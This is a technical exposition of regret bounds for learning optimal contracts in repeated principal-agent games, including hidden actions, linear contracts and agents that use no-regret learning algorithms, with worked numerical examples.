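The last column sets all constants and logarithmic factors to 1. A client who replaces two quality grades with five can write a better contract, but by these figures she may lose about 90,000 more over a million rounds while learning it. The finer grades would have to improve the best contract by about 0.09 per round to offset that loss.

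The proof of the upper bound has five steps.

**The client can set the lowest payment to zero.** If she pays 0.1 for a poor translation and 0.404 for a good one, the translator has the same incentive to work carefully as with payments of 0 and 0.304, but the client pays 0.1 more in every round. She can therefore ignore contracts whose lowest payment is above zero, which leaves m − 1 payment differences to choose. If two actions are tied for the translator, they stay tied when 0.1 is subtracted from every payment, but he might break the tie differently. Ai and colleagues show that moving the payments very slightly towards the full values of the outcomes makes up for any resulting loss.

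**Use the agent's choices to order his responses.** For any two contracts f and g,

(P(f) − P(g))·(f − g) ≥ 0

To prove this, suppose that one type of agent chooses an action with outcome probabilities p and cost c under contract f, and one with probabilities q and cost d under contract g. Each choice is at least as good for him as the other under the contract in force, so

p·f − c ≥ q·f − d and q·g − d ≥ p·g − c

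Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (p − q)·(f − g) ≥ 0. Averaging over types gives the result.

Economists call this kind of argument revealed preference. With two outcomes, it means that a larger bonus never makes a good translation less likely. With more outcomes, a change in payments moves the probabilities in the same overall direction, though the probability of an outcome may fall even when its payment rises. The probabilities can still jump, but the inequality limits the direction of the jump. Zhu and colleagues derived their safe direction from the same inequality.

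**Add the response to the contract.** Let x be the list of payment differences and Q(x) the probabilities of the corresponding outcomes. Ai and colleagues describe each contract by the sum

z = x + Q(x)

which they call the Minty coordinate, after the mathematician G. J. Minty. For the translator, x is the bonus and Q(x) is the chance of a good translation.

| Bonus x | Chance of a good translation Q(x) | Minty coordinate z | Her average profit |
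|---|---|---|---|
| 0.303 | 0.2 | 0.503 | 0.139 |
| 0.304 | 0.7 | 1.004 | 0.487 |
| 0.305 | 0.7 | 1.005 | 0.487 |

The first two bonuses are almost equal but lead to very different profits, and their Minty coordinates are far apart. The last two have similar coordinates and similar profits. This holds in general. For two contracts with differences x and y, the squared distance between their Minty coordinates is

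|x − y|² + |Q(x) − Q(y)|² + 2(Q(x) − Q(y))·(x − y)

and by the previous step the last term is never negative. Two contracts with nearby coordinates therefore have similar payments and also lead to similar outcome probabilities. Her profit depends only on these two things, so it must be similar too.

**Search over Minty coordinates.** The principal doesn't know Q, so she can't calculate which contract has a given coordinate. Ai and colleagues have her lay a grid over all the values that z could take and run a separate procedure, which they call a simulator, for each grid point. A simulator starts with equal payments and adjusts them after each outcome it sees:

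new x = x − (x + X − z)/(n + 1)

Here n counts the rounds in which the principal has used this simulator. X has an entry for each payment difference, equal to 1 if the corresponding outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. If a step would take the payments outside the allowed range, the simulator uses the nearest allowed contract instead.

For the translator, this rule makes the bonus a running average of z − X, where X is 1 for a good translation and 0 for a poor one. For the simulator with z = 1.004, if the bonus is too low, the translator works carelessly, good translations become rare and the average rises. If it is too high, good translations are common enough to bring it back down. The bonus settles near 0.304, so about 70% of the translations must have been good, since 1.004 − 0.70 = 0.304. The translator must therefore have worked carefully in nearly every round.

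A grid point need not be the coordinate of any actual contract. The table gives the long-run result for several values of z.

| Grid point z | Bonus settles near | Share of good translations | Her average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.200 | 20% | 0.160 |
| 0.750 | 0.304 | 45% | 0.310 |
| 1.000 | 0.304 | 70% | 0.484 |
| 1.004 | 0.304 | 70% | 0.487 |
| 1.100 | 0.400 | 70% | 0.420 |

No bonus has a coordinate of 0.750, so that simulator keeps crossing the threshold and the translator works carefully only about half the time. But the client's profit now changes gradually with z, and missing 1.004 by 0.004 costs her only 0.003 per round.

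In each round she uses a version of the UCB rule to pick one simulator, and the others stay paused. The uncertainty bonus is larger than in ordinary UCB because it must also account for the poor contracts a simulator posts before it settles.

With grid spacing ε, the best simulator loses about ε per round, or Tε over T rounds. There are about ε^(−(m−1)) simulators, and choosing among K simulators adds a loss on the order of √(TK). The two losses are equal when ε is about T^(−1/(m+1)), and the total loss is then of order T^(m/(m+1)).

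This rate requires the first and third steps. The first reduces the grid's dimension by one, and the third means the grid does not have to cover a profit function with jumps.

The policy is impractical beyond a few outcomes. With a million rounds, Ai and colleagues' formulas give about 18,000 simulators for three outcomes and 13 million for five, so with five the principal could not try each simulator even once. Their bound also has very large logarithmic factors, including the cube of a logarithm. For three outcomes, it does not fall below T until T reaches several hundred trillion, even with the best spacing and the unspecified constant set to 1. Zhu and colleagues' bound falls below T sooner, although it grows faster. Ai and colleagues report no simulations, so it is unclear how the policy would perform at shorter horizons.

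### What she gains from seeing the outcome

The simulators require the principal to know which outcome occurred, and her profit alone may not reveal it. If she pays the agent 0.5 for an outcome worth 0.8 and nothing for one worth 0.3, her profit is 0.3 in both cases. She could update her average profit, but she could not tell which entry of X should be 1.

The outcome category gives a simulator a noisy reading of all the outcome probabilities, which shows how to adjust the payments. A profit figure shows only how well the current contract did in that round. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm needs only profit, so their slower rate also applies to a principal who sees nothing else. Ai and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover that case.

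It is reasonable to assume that the principal sees the outcome's category, since the parties have to agree on the outcome before she can pay. She still doesn't learn what the agent did, but the policy can find a nearly optimal contract without identifying any action or its cost.

### Why regret cannot grow more slowly

To prove the matching lower bound, Ai and colleagues construct a game in which many contracts look equally good and one of them may be slightly better. With two outcomes and steps of ε = 0.01, the agent has a slightly more productive action for each extra 0.01 of bonus, up to 0.25. He succeeds with probability 0.556 at a bonus of 0.10 and with probability 0.625 at a bonus of 0.20. The principal earns 0.5 in both cases, and she cannot earn more by choosing a different bonus.

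In each variant of the game, one action costs the agent about six millionths less. This lets the principal induce it with a slightly smaller bonus and earn between 0.0002 and 0.0003 more than 0.5. To find out which action it is, she has to offer a bonus in the narrow range where the lower cost changes his choice, since he chooses as before at any other bonus. Even in that range, his probability of success changes by less than 0.01, so she needs on the order of 1/ε², or 10,000, rounds to detect the change.

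With m outcomes, the special contract could be in any of about ε^(−(m−1)) separate regions, one for each combination of payments. Checking them all takes about ε^(−(m+1)) rounds. If the game has no more rounds than that, then in at least one variant the principal probably fails to find the right region and loses on the order of ε per round. Setting ε to about T^(−1/(m+1)) gives a total loss on the order of T^(m/(m+1)) over T rounds.

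All the agents in this construction have the same type, so differences between agents do not explain the rate. But the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, so a principal whose agent has few actions may do better. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (2023) studies that case. Poiani and colleagues achieve regret of order √T for any number of outcomes when the agent has two actions and one fixed type.

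### A dispute about counting outcomes

Zhu and colleagues had already published a lower bound of order T^(1 − 1/(m+2)). Their theorem defines m as the total number of outcomes, but the proof uses m outcomes plus a null outcome, which is worth nothing to the principal. If m counts every outcome, as it does in their upper bound, the exponent should be 1 − 1/(m+1), which equals m/(m+1).

| All outcomes, including the null | Lower bound as the theorem states it | Lower bound with the proof's count | Ai and colleagues' rate |
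|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(3/4) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| 3 | T^(4/5) | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| 5 | T^(6/7) | T^(5/6) | T^(5/6) |

The version in the second column cannot be right, since Ai and colleagues' policy has lower regret than that version allows. In discussing the two-outcome case, Zhu and colleagues set m to 1, which fits the count in the proof.

Ai and colleagues also found an error in Zhu and colleagues' proof for three or more outcomes. Both constructions lower the cost of one action by a small amount Δ. Zhu and colleagues treat the payment for each outcome separately and let each fall until the agent loses Δ by staying with that action. With three outcomes, two payments can fall this way, so the agent loses 2Δ but saves only Δ on the cost. He therefore takes a different action, and the principal doesn't get the profit that the proof assigns to that contract. Ai and colleagues' construction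 limits the agent's total loss across all payments to Δ. Zhu and colleagues' exponent is still correct if m counts every outcome, but for three or more outcomes the valid proof is Ai and colleagues'.

Dütting and colleagues explain in their October 2026 survey that with two outcomes the best contract is linear, and that a principal can learn the best linear contract with regret of order T^(2/3). But they still give Zhu and colleagues' upper and lower bounds as the state of the art, with m as the number of all outcomes. For two outcomes, this would mean that no algorithm can achieve regret below order T^(3/4).

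## Hidden actions with simpler contracts or more information

The general rate of T^(m/(m+1)) is almost linear when there are many outcomes, but it allows for every possible contract and worst-case agents. A principal can learn faster if she considers fewer contracts or has more information about the agent.

### Paying a fixed share

With a linear contract, the agent's share of whatever the outcome is worth is the only number the principal has to learn.

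Raising a single payment can make the agent reduce his effort, but raising his share can't, because it raises every payment in proportion to the value of the outcome. Overshooting the best share by ε therefore costs the principal at most ε, as in the games where she sees the action.

An evenly spaced grid of shares is therefore good enough, because some grid point always lies just above the best share. Zhu and colleagues run a standard bandit algorithm on such a grid. With a million rounds and 100 shares, 0.01 apart, the principal loses up to 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total, by using only shares on the grid. The principal loses about √(100 × 1,000,000), also 10,000, while learning which of the 100 shares is best. Balancing the two losses in this way gives regret of order T^(2/3), however many outcomes, actions or types of agent there are.

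Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so the rate is Θ(T^(2/3)) up to logarithmic factors. The log log T rate for observed, deterministic rewards cannot be achieved here, because each outcome is a single noisy sample of what a share is worth.

### Finding the jumps in profit

The lower bound relies on an agent with about T^(1/3) actions, which is 100 actions when T is a million rounds. If the agent has only n actions, the principal's profit jumps at most n − 1 times as the share rises. Between jumps, her profit falls steadily because she pays more for the same work. The best share is therefore either zero or the lowest share that induces some action. If she knew where the jumps were, she would face an ordinary bandit problem with n arms.

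Small jumps are hard to find, because detecting a difference of Δ in average reward takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds. An earlier pricing algorithm searches for all the jumps before doing anything else, so its regret bound gets worse as the jumps get smaller. The algorithm in *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* avoids this problem by looking for large jumps first and discarding poor shares before looking for smaller ones. It starts with Δ at 1/2 and repeats three steps, halving Δ each time.

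1. The principal tests both ends of each range of shares she is still considering. If the average rewards at the two ends differ by at least Δ, she cuts the range in half and tests each half in the same way. She stops when the difference is smaller than Δ or the range is narrower than 1/T.
2. She takes the highest profit she has measured as her estimate of the best possible profit.
3. She discards every share that would fall short of this estimate even after a generous allowance for error, roughly 2Δ.

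In the translator example, the translator works carelessly at shares below 0.304 and carefully at shares above it. If the client's averages are accurate, she has discarded every share below 0.304 and every share above about 0.66 by the end of the round of tests with Δ = 1/8. The next round lowers the upper limit to about 0.48.

Each time Δ halves, a test takes four times as many rounds, but the remaining shares lose only about half as much per round. The loss therefore doubles at each stage, and the last stage accounts for most of the total. By then Δ is about √(n/T), so regret is of order √(nT), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, this is about 1,700 with three actions and 10,000 with 100, the same as for the even grid. The paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate when n is between 3 and T^(1/3). If the agent's type varies at random among d possibilities,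 profit can have d times as many jumps, and the regret bound becomes √(ndT).

But the logarithmic factors are large. If the translator's client had a million rounds and used the sample sizes in the proof, she would spend more than 800,000 rounds on the first three stages. She would probably do better with an even grid over that many rounds.

### Two actions and an unknown cost

Poiani and colleagues allow any contract with payments between 0 and 1, but their principal already knows how likely each outcome is when the agent chooses high effort and when he chooses low effort. She doesn't know how costly effort is to him.

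One of their illustrations has four outcomes:

| Value of the outcome | Probability with low effort | Probability with high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% |

High effort raises the average reward from 0.48 to 0.71. Low effort costs the agent nothing.

A contract specifies four payments, but the agent's choice depends only on how much more he expects to be paid for high effort than for low effort. He chooses high effort if this gap is at least as large as his cost. For each gap, the principal needs to consider only the cheapest contract that creates it, which she can find by linear programming. She then has to choose only the gap, which is the highest cost at which the agent will still choose high effort.

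The cheapest way to create a gap is to pay for the outcomes that most clearly indicate effort. The outcome worth 0.5 never follows low effort, so the principal pays for it first. Once that payment reaches the limit of 1, she adds a payment for the outcome worth 0.8, and finally one for the outcome worth 1.

| Pay gap | She adds to the payment for the outcome worth | Extra expected payment per 0.01 of gap | Distance between grid points |
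|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 0.20 to 0.23 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

She has no reason to create a gap above 0.23, because high effort earns her only 0.23 more than low effort.

As with linear contracts, a principal who sets the gap slightly too large loses at most the resulting increase in the expected payment. But that increase can be steep, as the third column shows, so with a grid of evenly spaced gaps the principal could overpay by a lot. Poiani and colleagues instead place the grid points so that the expected payment rises by the same amount ε from each point to the next. The last column shows the result for ε = 0.05. The expected payment can't exceed 1, so the grid has only about 1/ε points, however many outcomes there are.

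A bandit algorithm on this grid has regret of order T^(2/3) against the best unrestricted contract, even if an adversary chooses a different cost in each round. Poiani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate, even if the costs are drawn from a smooth distribution.

If the agent's cost stays the same, the principal can find it by binary search, and her regret falls to order √T. To test a guess, she posts the cheapest contract that would persuade an agent with that cost to exert high effort. She can't observe his effort, so she repeats the contract and counts the outcomes that are more likely with high effort. In the example, the agent produces something of value 80% of the time with high effort and 50% of the time with low effort, so she infers high effort if the share exceeds 65%. After about 300 rounds, the chance that she is wrong is at most one in a million. About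 20 tests narrow his cost to within a millionth. She then moves the payments slightly towards the full values of the outcomes, as a safety margin, and keeps that contract for the remaining rounds.

When the two levels of effort produce similar outcomes, the tests take longer, but a wrong choice loses the principal less. If the outcome probabilities differ by D in total, a test takes on the order of 1/D² rounds and loses at most on the order of D in each, so the total loss is at most on the order of 1/D. If D is below 1/√T, the principal never pays, which loses at most on the order of √T over all T rounds. Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order.

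### An unknown agent with few actions

The principal in *Learning Optimal Contracts* knows nothing about the agent's actions, not even how many there are. She faces the same agent in every round and may use any contract with payments below a limit set in advance. The paper shows that without a limit, no fixed number of rounds would be enough to find a good contract, because it might need a larger payment than any she had tried.

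The difference in the agent's payoff between any two actions is linear in the payments, so the contracts that induce a given action form a region with flat sides. Inside that region, the principal's profit is also linear, so she can find the best contract there by linear programming. The Discover-and-Cover algorithm maps these regions even though the principal never observes the agent's actions.

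1. **Discover.** The principal posts a contract many times and records how often each outcome occurs. If the frequencies are close to a set she has seen before, she assumes that the agent is responding in the same way. If they are new, she adds them to her list of responses. If they match several entries, she merges those entries. Any change to the list makes her start the map again, but with n actions this happens at most 2n times.
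2. **Cover.** For each response, she keeps an inner region of contracts that she has matched to it and an outer region of contracts that might still belong to it. She tests the corners of the outer region. When a corner produces a different response, she runs a binary search along the line from that corner to the inner region, finds the boundary and cuts off the part beyond it. The map is complete when the inner and outer regions coincide.
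3. **Choose.** She calculates the best contract in each region, picks the best of these and moves its payments slightly towards the full values of the outcomes.

The last adjustment protects her from small errors in the boundaries, but an error of η in the agent's incentives can reduce her payoff by about √η. To keep her loss below ρ per round, she needs to know his incentives to within about ρ². She needs on the order of 1/ρ⁴ rounds to measure outcome frequencies that precisely. She then uses the chosen contract in the remaining rounds and loses up to ρT. The losses from measuring and from using the contract balance when ρ is about T^(−1/5), so regret is of order T^(4/5).

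The full bound also contains a factor of mⁿ, because the number of corners grows quickly with the number of actions. When the paper appeared in 2023, the bound's dependence on T was the best available for three or more outcomes. Ai and colleagues' newer policy has a lower exponent for two or three outcomes and the same exponent for four. With ten outcomes and three actions, Discover-and-Cover has the lower exponent, but its factor of mⁿ is 1,000. If the other factors are set to 1, its bound becomes the smaller of the two only after more than 10²⁷ rounds.

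### An agent who chooses almost his best action

All of these methods assume that the agent takes exactly his best action. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, assume only that his payoff is less than δ below the maximum. Among the actions that meet this condition, he takes the one worst for the principal.

In the translator example, a bonus of 0.304 only just makes careful work worthwhile, so this translator would work carelessly. If δ is 0.01, the client must make careful work better for him than careless work by 0.01, which requires a bonus of 0.324. Her profit falls from 0.487 to 0.473.

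The loss can be much larger in other games, but Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that a suitable contract always limits it to 2√δ − δ per round, or 0.19 when δ is 0.01. The principal again moves the payments a fraction α of the way towards the outcomes' full values. This costs her a share α of her profit but limits the harm from the agent's mistakes to about δ/α. The total loss is smallest when α is √δ.

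If the principal doesn't know the agent, she can run an ordinary bandit algorithm on an evenly spaced grid of contracts. Her regret against the best contract for this kind of agent is of order T^(1 − 1/(2(m+1))), up to logarithmic factors. Against the best contract for an agent who never makes mistakes, the bound is larger by 2√δ·T, which is linear in T unless δ shrinks as T grows.

### Seeing the action afterwards

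A principal may see what the agent did and still pay by outcome. For instance, a video platform knows what a creator has posted but may pay a share of the advertising revenue. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study this kind of game in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*. The principal recognises the agent's type, posts a payment for each outcome and sees the agent's action at the end of the round.

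Their upper bounds for an agent who considers only the current round are as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem.

| What she can pay for | Does she know his costs? | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | No | √T |
| Outcomes, with the action visible afterwards | No | T^(2/3) |
| Outcomes, with the action visible afterwards | Yes | √T |

When the principal sees the action, she can estimate its outcome probabilities by counting how often each outcome follows it. She also sees which action each contract induces, so she can search for the contracts at which the agent switches actions. Wu and colleagues combine such a search with a standard bandit algorithm. If the principal also knows the agent's costs, she can use her estimates of the outcome probabilities to calculate where he will switch.

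In the translator example, a client who can see how carefully the translator works can find the lowest effective bonus to within 1/10,000 in 14 offers. If she sees only the translations, she needs about 75 rounds at each bonus to keep the chance of a wrong answer below one in 10,000, or about 1,000 rounds in all. She also has to know in advance how often careful and careless work succeed.

The exponent of 2/3 does not depend on the number of outcomes. The hidden-action rate has the same exponent for two outcomes, but for ten outcomes it is T^(10/11). Seeing the action does not explain the whole difference, because Wu and colleagues also make technical assumptions and leave out constants that may be large, while the hidden-action rate must also hold for random types and agents with a huge number of actions.

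### What a simpler contract gives up

If the agent really has only two actions, a principal who uses this fact loses nothing, because the benchmark is still the best contract of any form. But restricting herself to linear contracts may limit what she can earn, even after she has learned everything.

In Poiani and colleagues' illustration, suppose high effort costs the agent 0.12. The best contract pays 1 for the outcome worth 0.5, 0.2 for the outcome worth 0.8 and nothing for the others. The expected payment is 0.14, which leaves the principal with 0.57 per round. A linear contract has to pay the most for the outcome worth 1, which is nearly as common with low effort as with high. The agent would need a share of about 0.52 to choose high effort, which would leave the principal with 0.34. Her best linear contract pays nothing and leaves her with 0.48.

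She therefore loses 0.09 per round by using the linear contract, in addition to what she loses while learning. The table compares three principals with one who earns 0.57 from the start. It uses the growth rates for four outcomes and two actions, with all constants and logarithmic factors set to 1.

| Contracts she considers | What she knows | Total loss at T = 10,000 | Total loss at T = 1,000,000 |
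|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only | nothing about the agent | 1,041 | 91,414 |
| Any | nothing about the agent | 1,585 | 63,096 |
| Any | everything except his cost | 100 | 1,000 |

By these figures, a principal who knows nothing about the agent does better with linear contracts until somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 rounds. In practice, unrestricted contracts would probably become better much later, because their constants are large. If she already knows the outcome probabilities, she has no reason to restrict herself to linear contracts, since she can learn the best contract of any form with regret of order √T.

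## An agent who runs a no-regret learning algorithm

An agent who must learn his own rewards faces a bandit problem, which he may solve with a standard algorithm such as UCB. These algorithms explore, so in any round he may refuse a generous offer to learn the reward from another action. A principal who doesn't know his algorithm can't predict this. But she may be able to assume that he has no regret, meaning that his average shortfall against the best fixed action goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, use an assumption of this kind instead of the stronger one, standard in economics, that the principal and the agent start with the same beliefs about an uncertain world.

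### Searching in blocks

Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, study a downstream firm (the principal) that pays an upstream polluter (the agent) to change how much it produces. Both are still learning what each level of production is worth to them. Under the Coase theorem, bargaining over such payments leads to the best joint outcome, but textbook versions assume that both sides know their own payoffs. They prove that payments still work when both sides are learning, because the joint surplus lost is at most the sum of the two firms' regrets. Without payments, a polluter that runs a no-regret algorithm settles on the level that is best for itself, and if another level is better for the two firms together, the loss grows linearly over time.

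The agent sees each round's offer before he acts. Scheid and colleagues assume that if the payment for each action stays constant for a block of N rounds, then with high probability his total shortfall in that block is at most C·N^κ, where κ is below 1. For a version of UCB that takes the payments into account, κ is 1/2.

Suppose C is 1 and a block lasts 10,000 rounds, so the agent can lose at most 100. If the offer makes an action better than every alternative by 0.1, he loses at least 0.1 each time he refuses it, so he can refuse at most 1,000 times. If the action is better by only 0.01, he could refuse it all 10,000 times. The principal would then learn nothing from his choices, and would need a longer block to detect such a small difference.

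The paper's algorithm, BELGIC, adapts the binary search from IPA. The principal repeats each offer for a whole block and counts how often the agent takes the action. If he nearly always takes or nearly always refuses it, she narrows the range as before, with a small allowance for error. If he often takes it and often refuses it, the offer must be close to the minimal incentive, and the search for that action ends.

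The principal then runs a bandit algorithm at the prices she has found, but with a much larger safety margin than the 1/T in IPA. An agent offered a margin of δ loses about δ each time he refuses, so if his regret is √T, he can refuse up to √T/δ times. The principal loses about δT by overpaying and about √T/δ through his refusals. These losses are about equal when δ is T^(−1/4), which gives her regret of order T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, with constants set to 1, she overpays by about 0.03 per round, or 32,000 in total, and loses about another 32,000 through refusals.

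For other values of κ, the exponent is (1 + κ)/2, which is always larger than κ. Scheid and colleagues conclude that the principal never learns faster than the agent, but they show this only for their upper bound and do not prove that she could not do better.

The constants are also very large. With five actions and an agent who uses UCB, the bound falls below T only after more than 10²⁰ rounds. The recommended schedule uses blocks of T^(3/4) rounds, so the search would take about 790,000 rounds of a million-round game. The paper's simulation has ten actions and 5 million rounds, but the search alone would need 6.3 million rounds under that schedule, so the simulation must have used a shorter one. The simulation does show the polluter moving to the jointly best level of production when the other firm can pay him.

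### An agent who never explores

Liu and Ratliff object that the block assumption excludes a simple and realistic agent, the greedy learner who always takes the action with the highest average reward so far plus payment. In their example, there are two actions that pay either 0 or 1. Action 1 pays 1 with probability 0.1, and action 2 pays 1 with probability 0.9. The agent's initial estimate for both is zero. In the first round, the principal pays him to try action 1, and with probability 0.1 he receives 1. From then on she offers only a tiny payment on action 2. His average for action 1 falls but never reaches zero, while his estimate for action 2 stays at zero because he never tries it. So he takes the worse action for the rest of the game and loses 0.8 per round on average.

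This agent is a valid counterexample. The block assumption allows failures only with a probability that shrinks as blocks get longer, but he fails with probability one in ten at any block length. Many shoppers probably behave like this agent, buying what has pleased them so far without experimenting.

Weakening the assumption would not make the block search work for a greedy learner, because his beliefs change whenever he tries an action, so a price from one block may be wrong in the next. Liu and Ratliff's method for him has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best offers given his current beliefs. This rate is lower than T^(3/4), partly because a greedy learner's choices follow directly from his averages, while a no-regret agent may use any algorithm that satisfies the assumption.

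### Profiting from his memory

An agent can also violate the block assumption by relying on past payoffs instead of the current offer. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows that a principal can profit from this. The agent in that paper uses a mean-based algorithm, which keeps a running total of what each action would have earned him and rarely picks one that is clearly behind. Formally, for some γ that goes to zero as T grows, he takes an action with probability at most γ whenever its total trails another's by more than γT. Multiplicative weights, a common method that favours actions with higher totals, and Exp3 are both mean-based.

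In their example, a success is worth 1 to the principal and a failure nothing. The agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs him 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs him 1/2 and always succeeds. If the principal offers him the same share in every round, she earns at most 1/3 per round on average. She can earn this with a share of 1/3, which induces moderate effort, or 2/3, which induces full effort.

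Now suppose the game lasts 12,000 rounds, and she offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first 6,000 and nothing after that. The table shows what each action would have earned him in total, ignoring the small extra amount and the rounds he needs to learn.

| After round | Doing nothing | Moderate effort | Full effort | What he does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | moderate effort |
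| 9,000 | 0 | 500 | −500 | moderate effort |
| 12,000 | 0 | 0 | −2,000 | the game ends |

When the payments stop, the total for full effort falls by 1/2 per round and the total for moderate effort by only 1/6. The agent therefore switches to moderate effort and continues it without pay until its total reaches zero. The principal earns 2,000 in the first half and 3,000 in the second, for a total of 5,000, compared with 4,000 from the best static contract.

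The agent earns 1,000 in the first half and loses it in the second. He ends with zero, which is also the most any fixed action would have earned him, so he has no regret over the whole game. But in the second half alone, when the payments are constant at zero, he loses 1,000 compared with doing nothing, which the block assumption rules out.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that if the principal uses only linear contracts, some free-fall contract is the best way to change the share over time. The agent responds to the average share so far, so a payment has the same effect on his later choices whether she makes it early or late. Paying early keeps the average higher in the meantime, so he takes more productive actions for longer. To find the best free-fall contract, she compares pairs of shares at which he switches actions, with one as the starting share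 and one as the average when the game ends. With more than two outcomes and unrestricted contracts, a more complicated scheme may be better, and the best one is not known.

The agent can gain too. The paper's proof uses a family of games with many actions, but three actions are enough to show how it works.

| Effort | Principal's expected reward | Agent's cost | Lowest share that induces it | Her payoff at that share | His payoff at that share |
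|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1/12 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 2.2 | 3/4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Large | 8 | 5.7 | 7/8 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The best static contract pays a share of 1/12, which leaves the principal with 1.10 per round and the agent with nothing. She does better by paying 7/8 for six sevenths of the game and nothing for the last seventh, when he makes a moderate effort unpaid. She then averages 1.43 per round and he averages 0.80. Stopping payment earlier wouldn't help her, because he would drop to a small effort before the end, which earns her only 1.2 per round. In the paper's family of games, her payoff rises by a factor that grows like the number of actions, and his by a factor that grows like the logarithm of that number.

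These results assume that the principal knows the game. She needs the agent's costs and the success rates to calculate where he switches actions. Guruganesh and colleagues remark that she could learn them by sampling, but they do not analyse how much she would lose by doing so.

She also needs to know when the game ends. If the first example continued to 24,000 rounds and she still paid nothing, the agent would stop working after round 12,000, and she would end up with 5,000 instead of the 8,000 from a static contract. If the game may last anywhere between T rounds and some multiple of T, she can still guarantee a small gain over the static contract at every possible length. But as the multiple grows, this guaranteed gain shrinks towards zero.

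### Limits on what she can gain or lose

An agent can protect himself with a no-swap-regret algorithm, a stronger kind of learning algorithm whose average swap regret goes to zero. Swap regret measures how much he could have gained by replacing one action with another in all the rounds where he took the first. In the free-fall example, he could have gained 1,000 by doing nothing in the rounds where he made a moderate effort, so his swap regret is 1,000 although his ordinary regret is zero.

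Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove bounds for contracts and related games, such as those where the principal influences the agent with information. They compare the principal's average payoff with U*, the most she could earn per round by committing to a strategy if the agent always responded optimally. With contracts, U* is the payoff from the best static contract. Reg and SReg are the agent's total regret and total swap regret over T rounds.

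| Agent's algorithm | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret algorithm | She can secure at least U* minus a term of order √(Reg/T) |
| Any no-swap-regret algorithm | She cannot get more than U* plus a term of order SReg/T |
| Mean-based | In some games she can get well above U* |

The principal can secure the lower bound with one fixed strategy, knowing only how large the agent's regret can be. The upper bound holds even if she knows his exact algorithm and changes her strategy in every round.

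If a no-swap-regret agent's regret and swap regret are both √T, or 100 over 10,000 rounds, and the constants are 1, the principal can secure U* − 0.1 and cannot exceed U* + 0.01. Her possible shortfall is larger than her possible gain because an agent who loses an average of δ per round may be taking an action that is worse for him by √δ in a fraction √δ of the rounds. She may lose a full reward in each of those rounds, or √δ on average.

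Over the whole game, this loss is of order T^(3/4), as in the block search, even though the principal here knows the game from the start. The rate in the block search may therefore be due more to the agent's mistakes than to the principal's ignorance. Lin and Chen prove that the principal sometimes cannot avoid a loss of this size, but their example involves information rather than payments.

The upper bound follows from grouping the rounds by the action the agent took. If he has little swap regret, then in each group his action was nearly the best response to the group's average contract. The principal therefore earns about what she would from offering that average contract as a static contract, and no static contract earns more than U*. The argument fails if the agent has private information, such as a buyer's valuation in an auction.

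Better protection can leave the agent worse off. In the example where both sides gain, if the agent used a no-swap-regret algorithm, the principal could do no better than the static share of 1/12, and the agent would earn nothing instead of 0.80.

In games that also depend on changing outside conditions, ordinary regret bounds can be too weak to make the agent predictable. An agent who knows more than the principal about what is coming can easily meet such a bound and still behave erratically. Camara and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, counterfactual internal regret, which measures how much better the agent could have done by using everything that his behaviour under other policies would reveal he knows.

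Near-ties between the agent's actions are another difficulty, because an agent who takes only an almost-best action may choose one that is much worse for the principal. Camara and colleagues assume that the agent's interests are close enough to the principal's for this not to matter. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) shows that the principal doesn't need this assumption with linear contracts, because she can choose shares that avoid these harmful near-ties.

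### Learning his rewards by paying him

A principal who does not know the agent's rewards and cannot rely on the block assumption has a harder problem. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why an ordinary binary search fails. If past payments have left the agent with 1,000 more than any fixed action would have earned, he can choose badly for about the next 1,000 rounds and still have no regret. The principal may then learn nothing about the agent's rewards from his response to the latest offer.

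The solution is to treat the payments as a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximise his reward plus payment and the principal acts as if she wanted to minimise it. The payments on his K actions must add up to K, so she can lower one only by raising others. Her best strategy is to make all his actions equally attractive. The payments then exactly offset the differences between his rewards, so the principal can infer those differences from the payments.

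She doesn't need to know his rewards to play this way. After each round, she lowers the payment on the action he took and raises the others by the same total amount. The customer in the first coffee example values the famous brand at 0.9 and the shop's own brand at 0.5. The owner starts by paying him 1 for either. In a game of 10,000 rounds, each purchase of the famous brand lowers its payment by about 0.007 and raises the other by the same amount. After 28 such purchases in a row, the payments are about 0.8 and 1.2, and both coffees are worth 1.7 to him. If he keeps buying the famous brand out of habit, the gap widens and he loses more with each purchase. The payments may swing, but their averages settle near 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference of 0.4 is the minimal incentive for the own brand.

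The proof uses only totals over the whole game, so it doesn't matter how slowly the agent reacts in any particular stretch. Let u_a be his reward from action a, measured so that the average over all actions is zero.

1. If the principal had paid exactly 1 − u_a for each action a, he would have received 1 in every round whatever he did. Her updating rule is itself a no-regret algorithm, so his actual total is at most T plus a term of order √(KT).
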